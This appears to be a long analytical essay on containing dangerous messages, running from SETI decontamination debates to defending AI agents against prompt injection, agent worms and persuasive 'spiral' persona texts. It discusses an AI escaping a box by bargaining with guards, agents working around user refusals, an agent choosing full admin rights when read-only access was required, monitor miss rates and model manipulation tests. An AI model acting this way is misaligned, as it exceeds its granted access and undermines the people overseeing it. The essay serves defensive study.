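In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), the physicist Richard Carrigan noted that biological contamination from space was a remote but recognised possibility, and argued that SETI signals might also contain harmful information. According to a SETI League press release, *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he wanted researchers to decontaminate signals much as NASA had handled the first moon rocks in 1969. He was concerned partly about SETI@home, in which millions of volunteers let their computers analyse data from a radio telescope.

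He proposed that researchers build a quarantine into the SETI network to trap damaging signals before they reached the internet, according to a 2005 newspaper report, *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*. They would analyse a message on a single isolated machine, according to the magazine Cosmos. They would also look for ways to "denature" signals, or make them harmless, and have all these measures ready before a real signal arrived, according to iTnews' *ET could hack internet*.

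Carrigan thought it would help to know the motives behind a message before reading too much of it. But the message itself may be the only evidence of those motives. In a 2006 paper quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), he warned that a message could easily be too large for its intent to be apparent. He estimated that an education through graduate school would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes. A person reading 250 words of plain text a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost four years to read one gigabyte.

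### Whether an alien program could run here

The usual objection is that a computer virus has to suit the machine it attacks, and a distant civilisation would know nothing about ours. Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, tested the idea using the most generous assumptions he could make in the aliens' favour. They still could not trigger a buffer overflow, the flaw that attackers on Earth most often exploited at the time, as the SETI League reports. (The Internet Worm's best-known method of entry was a buffer overflow.)

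Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute had a different reason for not worrying. He told a reporter that radio searches average the incoming signal over time, so they lose any detailed message, including a harmful one. This protects astronomers only during the search. Once they had found a signal, they would surely want instruments that could record its content. There might at least be time to prepare before then. Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, gives the example of the "Wow!" signal, which may have come from so far away that the telescope could register its energy but not any message in it.

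The objection about unfamiliar computers is strong against a virus that exploits a software flaw. One commenter on the 2006 article in Centauri Dreams argued that if a signal worked as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth. But the same commenter thought a Trojan horse was more plausible, because a message could describe a computer and supply a program for it. According to Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021), the description would need symbols for arithmetic, comparing two values, choosing between steps, and storing and reading data. These define an *interpreted language*, such as Python, which does not depend on any particular hardware.

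The receivers would then write the software to run the alien program, and run it to find out what it did. Like the game with a hidden function, such a program would do harm only if people chose to run it. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) discuss harmful messages from space as an "information hazard" in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, which stretches Bostrom's term if the message is a program.

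An interpreted language also gives the receivers some control. A program that can only calculate and store numbers cannot send anything over a network unless the receivers connect it to one. If the interpreter has no flaws, the program's output can affect the world only through the people who see it or the machines the receivers attach.

### The argument that certainty is impossible

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, replied that quarantine could never be completely reliable. Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

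1. A complex message needs a computer to read it.
2. Decoding the message may itself mean running its code.
3. Isolating the computer still leaves people whom a program could persuade to release it.
4. If there is some chance of escape in every period, escape will happen eventually.
5. So nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

The first premise is about practicality. Hippke and Learned grant that people could in principle examine any message on paper. Their example is a test message of 1,902,341 bits that another astronomer had published as a puzzle. It encodes a picture in black and white dots, so anyone who works this out can print it and study it away from a computer. A message full of equations, large technical diagrams and algorithms would be far harder to examine on paper.

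To support the second premise, they point to TeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. A TeX document is a set of instructions that the system carries out to produce the page, and the language can express any computation. Compression is another example. A sender who wanted to save transmission time would probably compress the message and include a program to unpack it, and nobody could carry out the program's billions of steps by hand.

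Neither example makes decoding dangerous in itself. A computer can display a TeX document's source text without running it, and people could write their own unpacking program from a description of the method. But Hippke and Learned need only the possibility that decoding runs harmful code, and their argument doesn't depend on a technical escape from containment. They let the reader imagine any safety equipment, such as a computer in a box on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it.

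The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose the message contains an AI that can hold a conversation. The researchers gain nothing from running it unless they talk to it, and it could offer them useful things in return for a little more freedom. Hippke and Learned add that the guards have feelings and private lives, that secrets leak, and that the public might come to favour release. They cite research on confining AI systems as evidence that even well-designed boxes are useless. That claim is stronger than necessary, since their argument requires only a small chance that someone gives in.

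The premise also requires something that can reply. A fixed text could persuade people too, but it could not bargain with a guard or change its approach after a refusal.

### How yearly risks add up

The fourth premise is a claim about probability, and as stated it is false. Write p₁ for the probability that the program escapes in the first year, p₂ for the probability that it escapes in the second year if it has not escaped before, and so on. The probability that it is still contained after n years is

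(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If the risk is 1% every year, the probability that containment lasts 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 years it is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero, so Hippke and Learned are right about this case.

Now suppose that the risk starts much higher, at 1/4, but halves each year. It never reaches zero, so there is some chance of escape in every period. The probability that containment lasts for ever is

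3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × 31/32 × … ≈ 0.58.

It drops to 75% after one year, 66% after two and 62% after three, but the later losses are so small that it never falls below 57%.

As long as no single year has a risk of 100%, escape is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. The chance of staying contained is the product of the factors 1 − p, where p is each year's risk. Each factor is at most e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero and escape is certain. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than 1/2. The chance of an escape after that year cannot exceed their sum, so a program still contained by then has a better than even chance of staying contained for ever.

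In the first example, 1% + 1% + 1% + … grows without limit. In the second, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … adds up to only 1/2. A falling risk does not always keep the sum finite. If the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the sum still has no limit, and the probability of containment after n years is 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 years.

Which example is more realistic depends on the people in charge. The risk might fall as they learned from near misses, or rise as they grew careless and handed over to successors who had forgotten the reasons for the rules. They could also end the experiment. If they ran the program for ten years with a 1% risk of escape each year and then destroyed every copy, the total risk of escape would be just under 10%.

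The long-term risk also depends on whether a figure such as 1% reflects uncertainty about the isolation itself. Suppose the isolation is equally likely to be perfect or to fail with a probability of 2% a year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in the first example, but there is a 50% chance that containment lasts for ever. Each year without an escape is some evidence that the isolation is perfect, so the estimated risk falls.

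Even when escape is certain eventually, it may take a very long time. At a constant escape risk of one in a million per year, the program would still have a 99% chance of being contained after 10,000 years.

Although the fourth premise fails, it still follows that perfect decontamination is impossible, because any risk in a single year rules out certainty. Hippke and Learned's further claim that the AI will be free at some point does not follow.

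### Messages that fit on paper

Hippke and Learned consider plain text and easily printed images free of the technical risk. Any harm from these would come from their meaning. For example, a threat to destroy the Sun might cause panic. They also advise people who send messages into space to stick to such simple formats and never transmit code.

The exemption covers reading, but not what readers do afterwards. People could type printed code into a computer or build something from a printed blueprint. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television series that Cooper describes, scientists follow instructions in a radio message and build a computer, which then tries to take over humanity. A quarantined computer would not have helped, because the danger began with the decision to build.

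For more complex messages, Hippke and Learned see only two choices, destroying the message or accepting the risk. Destroying it could work if one group had received it once. But it may be impossible if the signal repeats and amateurs can pick it up, and a group that destroys its own copy then only ensures that somebody else reads the message first.

In their last sentence, they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message, because they believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. Cosmos called this a remarkable about-face, but it is consistent to judge a risk worth taking even if it can't be removed. The argument for reading does, however, need numbers that nobody has. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as the benefits would be good, reading is worthwhile on average only when the chance of disaster is below about one in a million, and a "very small"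 risk could be above or below that.

### Cohen's proof about virus detectors

Instead of isolating a program, the receivers could try to check it first. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no checker can do this perfectly. (He is not the Cohen behind the Morris II experiments.) He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered.

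Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, which correctly determines whether any given program is a virus. Someone else can then write a program that contains the checker and runs it on the program's own code. If the result is "virus", the program stops and infects nothing. If the result is "not a virus", the program infects another program. Either result is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

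The same argument applies to actions other than infection. The contrary program could erase a disk or send a message when the checker classifies it as harmless, so no perfect checker exists for those actions either.

Cohen also showed that watching what a program does, instead of examining its text, does not solve the problem, because a virus uses the same computer services as legitimate programs. One of his examples is a *compiler*, which translates code written by people into a form that a machine can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, even if that is what its user wants.

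Cohen's proof assumes that the checker never approves a virus and never rejects a harmless program. A cautious filter can avoid the first mistake by making the second more often. It approves a program only if it can establish that the program is safe, and rejects everything else. If the filter rejects the contrary program, that program infects nothing when it runs. The filter has then rejected a harmless program, which it is allowed to do, so Cohen's contradiction does not arise.

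A filter that rejects everything is safe but useless. More practical filters approve programs of a limited form, such as those with no instruction that could alter another program. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) similarly replace the question of whether a program is a virus with a "risk assessment of security hazards", which a computer can always decide for a large class of program behaviours. Cohen considered detectors that would catch a large number of viruses but miss some and flag many harmless programs. Such a detector may be adequate for an office network, but not for a message where a single miss could be catastrophic.

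Accepting only printable images and plain text is also a cautious filter. It would reject a friendly civilisation's library if the library came as a program. The proof therefore leaves the receivers with a trade-off, since a stricter filter also rejects more of what they hoped to learn. A filter that examines only a program's operations also can't detect whether the program's output will persuade someone to do something unwise.

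### The current principles for handling a signal

The main international guidance is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), which replaced a 2010 version. Under the new principles, discoverers should first try to have more than one organisation confirm a signal with different instruments, and need not disclose their checks until they have confirmed it. They should then promptly make a full and open report to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations.

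The verification report should go through peer review and include the underlying data and "any detected information content". The IAA encourages open access to the data and wants copies kept in at least two repositories in different parts of the world, where scientists can use them. Nobody should reply to the signal until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and other representative bodies.

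The review in these principles checks whether the signal is real and the analysis sound. The principles don't require anyone to check whether the content is dangerous before releasing it, or restrict who may run a program found in it. The declaration calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and for "precautionary protocols", but the first phrase comes with instructions on storage and the second with instructions on protecting the evidence from tampering. Michael Garrett, the astronomer who led the revision, told Cooper in January 2026 that the new principles did not expressly address harmful content, though he thought the rules on archiving would indirectly reduce the risk. The rule against replying would stop people from obeying a message that told them to reply, but no similar rule covers an instruction to build something.

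Open sharing makes Carrigan's single isolated machine almost impossible. Suppose a hundred groups hold a dangerous program and each independently has a 1% chance of letting it out in a given year. The probability that none of them does is again 0.99^100, so the chance of an escape in the first year is 63%. With only one holder, the chance of an escape would take a century to reach 63%.

Cooper thinks the greatest risk in SETI may come from governments that hoard or fight over a message's contents. Secrecy would also be hard to keep, since confirming a signal normally requires a second observatory. One compromise would be to announce the discovery at once but hold back any part of the message that looks like a program until several independent groups had examined it in isolation. That would delay the full disclosure the principles now ask for, and would work only if nobody else could record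 the signal. The IAA plans to supplement the declaration with best-practice guidelines, which could set out such a procedure.

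## Containing code and prompts that ask to be run

Companies, software registries and AI developers can't wait for perfect decontamination, because they receive code and prompts to run every day. Such an artefact can do harm only if it arrives, the reader runs it, and the program reaches something worth stealing or damaging. To spread, it also has to send copies on. A defence can interrupt any of these four steps. *Containment* means limiting where an artefact can run, what it can reach and who can receive it. Since no checker can identify every harmful program, even an imperfect defence may be worth having.

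### Delivery

Email and web filters operate at this step, but a ClickFix page may contain nothing that they flag as harmful. Defenders have more control over software packages, because nearly everyone downloads them from a few registries.

Registries mostly check packages after publication. Automatic scanners and security companies examine new uploads, and the registry removes the malicious ones, but even a fast removal comes too late for anyone who has already installed the package. PyPI took about an hour to remove the package that Mythos 5 published. In September 2025, attackers tricked a maintainer with a phishing email and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other very popular npm packages, which stayed up for about two hours.

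Delaying installation gives the checks time to work. Several package managers, the programs that download and install packages, let users block any release younger than a set age. A limit of seven days would have blocked the packages in both of those cases, but not the malicious versions of XZ Utils, which were out for nearly five weeks before Freund found the code. Malware could still be discovered if every user waited, because security companies, like those that ran Mythos 5's package, inspect new releases straight away and have no reason to wait.

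A more serious drawback is that the delay also holds back security fixes. Attackers now often exploit a flaw within a day of its discovery, so users need a way to exempt urgent fixes. An attacker can then try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix.

*Provenance* is proof of where a package came from. A build service signs a statement that identifies the source code and the process that produced the package, and both npm and PyPI publish such statements. An attacker who has stolen only a maintainer's registry password can't produce one, so if a project's releases normally have a statement and a new one doesn't, that is a reason not to install it. Provenance might also have helped with XZ Utils, where part of the attack was in the release files but not the public source code. But it doesn't show that the builder is honest. An attacker who registers a package name that a language model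 invented can get a valid statement for the malware. Many legitimate packages also have no statement, so a developer who insisted on one would lose a lot of useful software.

For an AI agent, delivery includes every web page, file and email it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company screens this material for Claude Code, its coding agent. If text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the screening software adds a warning before passing it on. Because the software doesn't delete suspicious text, the agent can still read a legitimate article about prompt injection. The drawback is that the model the attacker is trying to fool still has to decide whether to follow the text.

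### The decision to run

A *macro* is a small program inside an Office document. In 1999 the Melissa macro mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022). From 2010, Office displayed a yellow bar with a button that users had to click before a macro could run. Harmful macros were rare for a few years, until criminals began sending documents with official-looking instructions to click the button, which tens of thousands of people followed.

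In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that let users run macros in Office files from the internet. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to these files, and Office now blocks macros in files with that label. To run one, users have to open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock", as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For the most common type of macro, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June. This is weaker evidence for the effect of Microsoft's macro block than it looks, because the lasting rollout to most users began on 27 July 2022, after this period. Microsoft had announced the block in February, and a similar one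 for an older type of macro the previous October, so attackers may have moved early. The counts also depended heavily on the activity of a few large criminal groups.

Later figures are more convincing. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros*, Proofpoint hardly saw any macros in early 2023, and IBM reported a 93% drop over a year in spam that carried them.

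Attackers switched to other files. While macros declined, Proofpoint saw campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rise by nearly 175%. A document taken out of a container did not have the Mark of the Web, so the block did not apply. The combined number of macro, container and shortcut campaigns fell only if there were initially fewer than 0.38 container and shortcut campaigns for each macro campaign (0.66 / 1.75). Microsoft partly fixed the container problem in November 2022, and attackers then used more PDF files.

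Check Point Research had hoped that some small-time criminals would give up if they had to pay for a way around the block. Microsoft (2025) found sellers charging $200 to $1,500 a month for kits that make ClickFix pages. Attackers do face such costs, then, but evidently many can afford them.

The block also inconvenienced offices that rely on macros. Microsoft suspended it in July 2022 after customer feedback, then resumed it with about a thousand more words of instructions, mostly on exempting trusted files, according to Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes*. A company can exempt a whole folder, but macros in a malicious document saved there will run too.

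Apple added a similar measure for pasted commands in macOS 26.4, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) dates to 24 March 2026. If someone who seldom uses Terminal pastes a command from a website, chatbot or message, the Mac blocks it and warns about scammers. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the alert has a "Paste Anyway" button, so it is more like Office's old yellow bar than its new block. Regular Terminal users don't get this alert and have only a separate check for known malware.

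Apple gives no figures for how many people the alert has stopped. By 8 April, fifteen days after the release, Jamf, a company that makes security software for Apple devices, had found attackers sending victims to Script Editor, another Mac program that can run code (Jamf's *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS*). This suggests that the alert was hindering them. But in August Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that still used Terminal, perhaps because many people had older versions of macOS.

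After attackers on Windows switched to the Run box, some went back to Windows Terminal in February 2026, which avoided the checks that defenders had built for the Run box, according to The Hacker News (2026). ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reported another such campaign in September. Terminal's warning about pasting several lines evidently did not deter these attackers. Microsoft recommends that companies remove the Run box from computers where nobody needs it. This has little downside but blocks only one route of attack.

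### Why an expected warning fails

Attackers can make a warning useless by telling the reader to expect it. Suppose a reader thinks a repair page has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and that a warning would appear for 90% of fraudulent commands but only 10% of honest ones. A warning multiplies the odds of fraud by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the reader should raise that estimate to 50%.

Now suppose the attackers have written on the page that the computer will display a routine security message because the repair changes a system setting. If a reader believes this and is certain that an honest repair would also trigger the warning, seeing it multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.9 / 1 = 0.9. The reader's estimate of the chance of fraud drops to about 9%, and the reader goes ahead slightly more confident than before.

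text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) makes a related point about Windows Terminal, whose warning helps only people who have some idea that they might be under attack. Apple's alert is harder to explain away because it describes the trick itself. Extra steps probably help less than one might think, since ClickFix victims follow instructions at least as long as those for unblocking a macro.

### Approval requests and fatigue

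Many AI agents ask the user for approval before they run a program or change a file. The main objection is that people who get many requests learn to approve them without reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

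Anthropic was comparing these testers with a product it wanted people to use. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also found evidence of fatigue. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make the effect clear, for example because it named a routine set-up script but not its contents.

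In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who are careful with code do not seem to be much more careful with actions. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the others. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show what caused the difference, but knowing about the dangers evidently does not guarantee caution.

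Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they do read some requests, though many of those rejections are probably about quality and not safety. These rates are a reason to save approval requests for a few important actions.

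*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task when a user denies permission. Claude Code's automatic checker tells the agent not to work around a refusal, and hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

### Separating instructions from outside text

The automatic checker is a second language model that approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so text in those documents can't influence it directly. If a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the checker receives only a proposal to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned.

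In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

In Anthropic's earlier, less favourable tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions, though the agent could usually continue another way.

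Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with the checker on. But the average success rate against Claude models without it was only 0.09%, so the checker had little to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because the attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

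### What the program can reach

Defenders at this step assume that somebody will run the program. In early 2025 Microsoft's analysts saw users run ClickFix commands on thousands of devices a month, even though the devices had attack-detection software. The analysts began collecting the web addresses in these commands and blocking them across customers' networks, so that a command could still run but couldn't download the malware. Attackers can register new addresses, so the blocking works only as long as defenders keep finding and blocking those too.

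A sandbox limits the files and network connections available to a program. Anthropic describes it as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Narrow permissions also take work to set up. In one case at Anthropic, the checker stopped an agent that had chosen a role with full administrative control when it was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent probably chose that role because working out the exact permissions takes more effort.

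An agent's saved memory needs its own limits, because a harmful instruction stored there can return in every later session. Claude Code's checker has rules against changing the agent's permission settings or installing programs that restart by themselves. A technical barrier is more reliable than a written rule. In the AgentWorm tests, a sandbox that discarded file changes stopped every infection, while a rule against making those changes did not. Discarding changes also makes the agent forget useful things, unless the owner reviews and saves them.

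### Onward spread

R depends partly on how many other agents an infected agent can contact. Suppose each message to a new agent has a 40% chance of infecting it. If each agent can contact only two others, R is at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the infection dies out. A limit of two new contacts a day is much weaker. R is still at most 0.8 if owners clean infected agents after one day, but it can reach 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 if they take three days. A daily limit therefore slows the spread, but stops it only if owners also find infected agents quickly. It also hinders agents that write to many customers.

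Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents, which gives harmful instructions another route. The second agent treats the first agent's instruction as the user's request, so a harmful instruction looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction against the user's request at the handover, while that comparison is still possible. It checks again when the results come back, in case the second agent has read something harmful, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning.

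### One document at all four steps

Suppose an agent at a company reads a supplier's document that contains instructions to run a file converter, which is really malware, and to forward the document to five colleagues' agents. The agent has separate tools for running programs and sending email.

| Defence | Does the malware run? | Does the document spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removes the document | No | No |
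| A filter adds a warning to the document | Only if the agent ignores the warning | Only if the agent ignores the warning |
| The user refuses to let the converter run | No | Yes |
| A sandbox isolates the converter | Yes, but it can't reach the company's files | Yes |
| The user refuses to let the email go out | Yes | No |
| The agent can't change its saved memory | Yes | Yes |

The sandbox doesn't stop the spread, because the agent sends the email with a different tool. OpenClaw's command limit had the same gap in the AgentWorm tests. Memory limits don't stop the run or the spread here, because both happen in one session, though they might keep the agent from repeating both the next day. Checking provenance wouldn't stop either if the supplier had built the malware and signed it.

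If each of the five agents has a 40% chance of forwarding the document, R is 5 × 0.4 = 2. A filter that removes 40% of copies reduces R to 1.2, and so does a limit of three recipients. Neither brings R below 1 alone, but together they reduce it to 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72.

That calculation assumes the filter catches or misses each copy independently, but the copies are identical, so a filter that misses one will probably miss them all. R would then be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the document could keep spreading unless the company lowered the limit to two recipients.

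## Reviewing persuasive material and deciding what to publish

A persuasive text acts on whoever understands it, so a reviewer can't judge it closely without risking being persuaded. Malware is easier to isolate, because an analyst can run it in a sandbox, watch what it does and wipe the machine afterwards. A reviewer who is persuaded by a text may approve it for that reason, and one who isn't may conclude too quickly that it is harmless.

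A reviewer's own reaction to a text is weak evidence of how it affects other people, and the more common mistake is probably to clear a text that is harmful. If a text would move one reader in 1,000 to do something harmful, the chance that it moves any of three reviewers is only 0.3%. It would take about 3,000 readers to have a 95% chance of finding one such person. Nostalgebraist found the spiral texts so boring that it took effort to finish the examples, but some users had spent months on them.

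### How Lopez handled the spiral texts

Lopez collected and recorded her cases for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* without AI assistance, to rule out "sabotage or corruption" in case things were far worse than she expected. An assistant running on the same model as the personas might have left out cases or described them too kindly. Working by hand removed that risk, but it meant she had to read much more of the material herself, and it limits the scale of a study. Moore and colleagues had a language model score 391,562 chat messages. Scoring that many by hand, at one a minute, would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

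Lopez also encrypts and archives the spores she finds. Encryption makes it harder for someone who comes across the file to paste a spore into a chatbot, or for an AI company to collect it as training data. But the archive is meant more to preserve the personas than to contain them. She says she keeps it to return a gesture of goodwill, after decoding messages between two personas that committed them to non-violence. She also accepts spores from users and hopes to run the personas together in a community if she gets funding.

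As she read, she also changed her mind about the talk of the Spiral. She first took it for mystical nonsense meant to manipulate users, then decided that the personas really cared about it, because they wrote about it so much to each other. She may have drawn a sound inference from new evidence, or the texts may have influenced her a little, and an outsider can't tell which. Any such influence was limited, since in the same post she calls most of the personas parasitic and urges AI companies to keep spiral texts out of their training data.

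### Safeguards for reviewers

If three people review a text separately and the majority decides, one person's lapse does not settle the matter. Suppose that the text has a 10% chance of winning over each reviewer, independently. The chance that it wins over at least two is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

But with three reviewers instead of one, the chance that the text persuades at least one reviewer rises from 10% to 27%. Adding reviewers therefore makes a wrong decision less likely but exposes more people to the risk of being persuaded. The calculation is also only right if the reviewers err independently, which is doubtful because all three read the same words. If one text in ten persuades everybody and the other nine persuade nobody, each reviewer still errs on 10% of texts, and so does the majority. Reviewers with different beliefs and backgrounds should share fewer weaknesses, provided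 they write down their judgements before talking to each other.

Another approach is for one person to read the original and summarize it, and for someone else to decide whether to publish it after reading only the summary. A summary removes the vivid style and reduces the number of claims, but it can still contain an argument that is persuasive in itself, and the person writing it may already have been persuaded by the text. *Mind Viruses* partly tested the effect of style on AI readers by rewriting texts. Removing the mystical style usually, but not always, made the ideas spread less well.

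The evidence on human readers is indirect and comes from other fields. Courts keep some evidence from jurors, and Bostrom lists the impartiality of juries among the widely accepted reasons for keeping people ignorant. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 studies by Nancy Steblay and colleagues suggests that courts are right to do this, because inadmissible evidence influenced mock jurors' verdicts even after a judge had told them to disregard it. A persuasive passage might likewise influence a reviewer who tries to set it aside.

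A summary can leave out signs that a source is unreliable. Before the Iraq war, American analysts relied on about a hundred reports of what a defector code-named Curveball had told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. He later admitted that he had invented the story. The Germans had not let American analysts interview him, and an American official who had met him doubted his reliability. The reports contained his claims without the signs that might have discredited him.

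Limits on exposure include shorter texts, shorter shifts and a pause between reading and deciding. Shortening a text may help less than expected. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points to the effect, so cutting a text from 40 claims to 10 might reduce its effect by only about 5 points. A pause looks more promising, since most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded by the follow-up. But the researchers did not measure how much fades overnight, and few reviewers can wait months.

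Content moderation offers some indirect evidence that long exposure can change beliefs. In 2019 The Verge reported that several people who moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix had come to believe conspiracy theories from the videos they reviewed, including one who promoted the idea that the Earth is flat. These are anecdotes with no comparison group. Moderators can view images in grey, which improved their mood in experiments at Google, but this helps with distress and does not make arguments less persuasive.

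If a reviewer sets a decision rule before reading a text, the rule keeps the text from influencing the standard used to judge it. For example, the reviewer could reject any text that contains a request to copy it, whatever reasons are given. This rule fails if the text contains no such request or if the reviewer makes an exception for it. It would also reject many harmless petitions. The warning that protected agents in *Mind Viruses* was a rule of this kind.

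Indirect evidence from medicine suggests that such commitments help people too. Before 2000, 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute found a benefit, according to a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin. After researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 found one. The trials may have changed in other ways too, but the drop fits the idea that people who choose their standard after seeing the results tend to find what they hoped for.

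Software can read a text before any person does. A simple program that searches for known phrases, or compares a message with its copies, cannot be persuaded because it does not interpret what it reads, but it misses a familiar argument in new words. A language model can recognise the argument, but the text may take control of the model, or the model may misreport it. Lopez showed five models a message made of emojis and alchemical symbols, told them only that it was intended for an AI, and asked what it meant. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned solemn passages about awareness and freedom. Kimi-K2 read the message as notes on protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 said it found no meaning, which Lopez considered a lie. A reviewer's understanding of the message would have depended on which model they used.

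A model that reads suspicious text should at least have no tools and no saved memory, so that a prompt that takes control of it can spread only into its report. A person still reads that report, so somebody has to check a sample of reports against the original texts.

### Testing a model's persuasion on people

AI companies have the reviewer's problem on a larger scale, because nobody can read in advance everything a model might write. Instead, they can measure the model's effect on volunteers. Google DeepMind (2026) records participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to the AI or to a comparison without AI, measures their attitudes again along with their behaviour, and then debriefs them.

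IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, personal finance or health, while a control group read information cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. They recorded whether participants changed their beliefs and whether they signed a petition, donated part of a bonus or invested in a fictional fund.

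The model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the researchers found "no clean mapping between propensity and efficacy metrics": more attempts at manipulation did not reliably produce more change. Human and automated reviewers therefore probably can't judge a text's effect by counting its manipulative passages. The model had the most influence on financial decisions and the least on health, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country or on one subject may not predict the results in another.

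A study like this measures average effects after a short conversation, so it could easily miss a rare but severe reaction. If one user in 100,000 developed a serious delusion, there would be less than a 10% chance of finding at least one case among 10,101 people, even if all of them had talked to the model. The delusions in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied also developed over much longer conversations, and no ethical experiment could try to produce them.

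### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

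The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially, because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

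Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If it reaches the critical level itself, Google has to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to agree before the model is released. Google sets these rules in advance, but it can move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. It can also consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less well protected.

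Google recommends moderate security against model theft for manipulation risks. It argues that very costly security isn't worthwhile because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That seems reasonable for a campaign to change opinions over months, but it is less convincing for a false repair page, where the reader needs to comply for only a few seconds.

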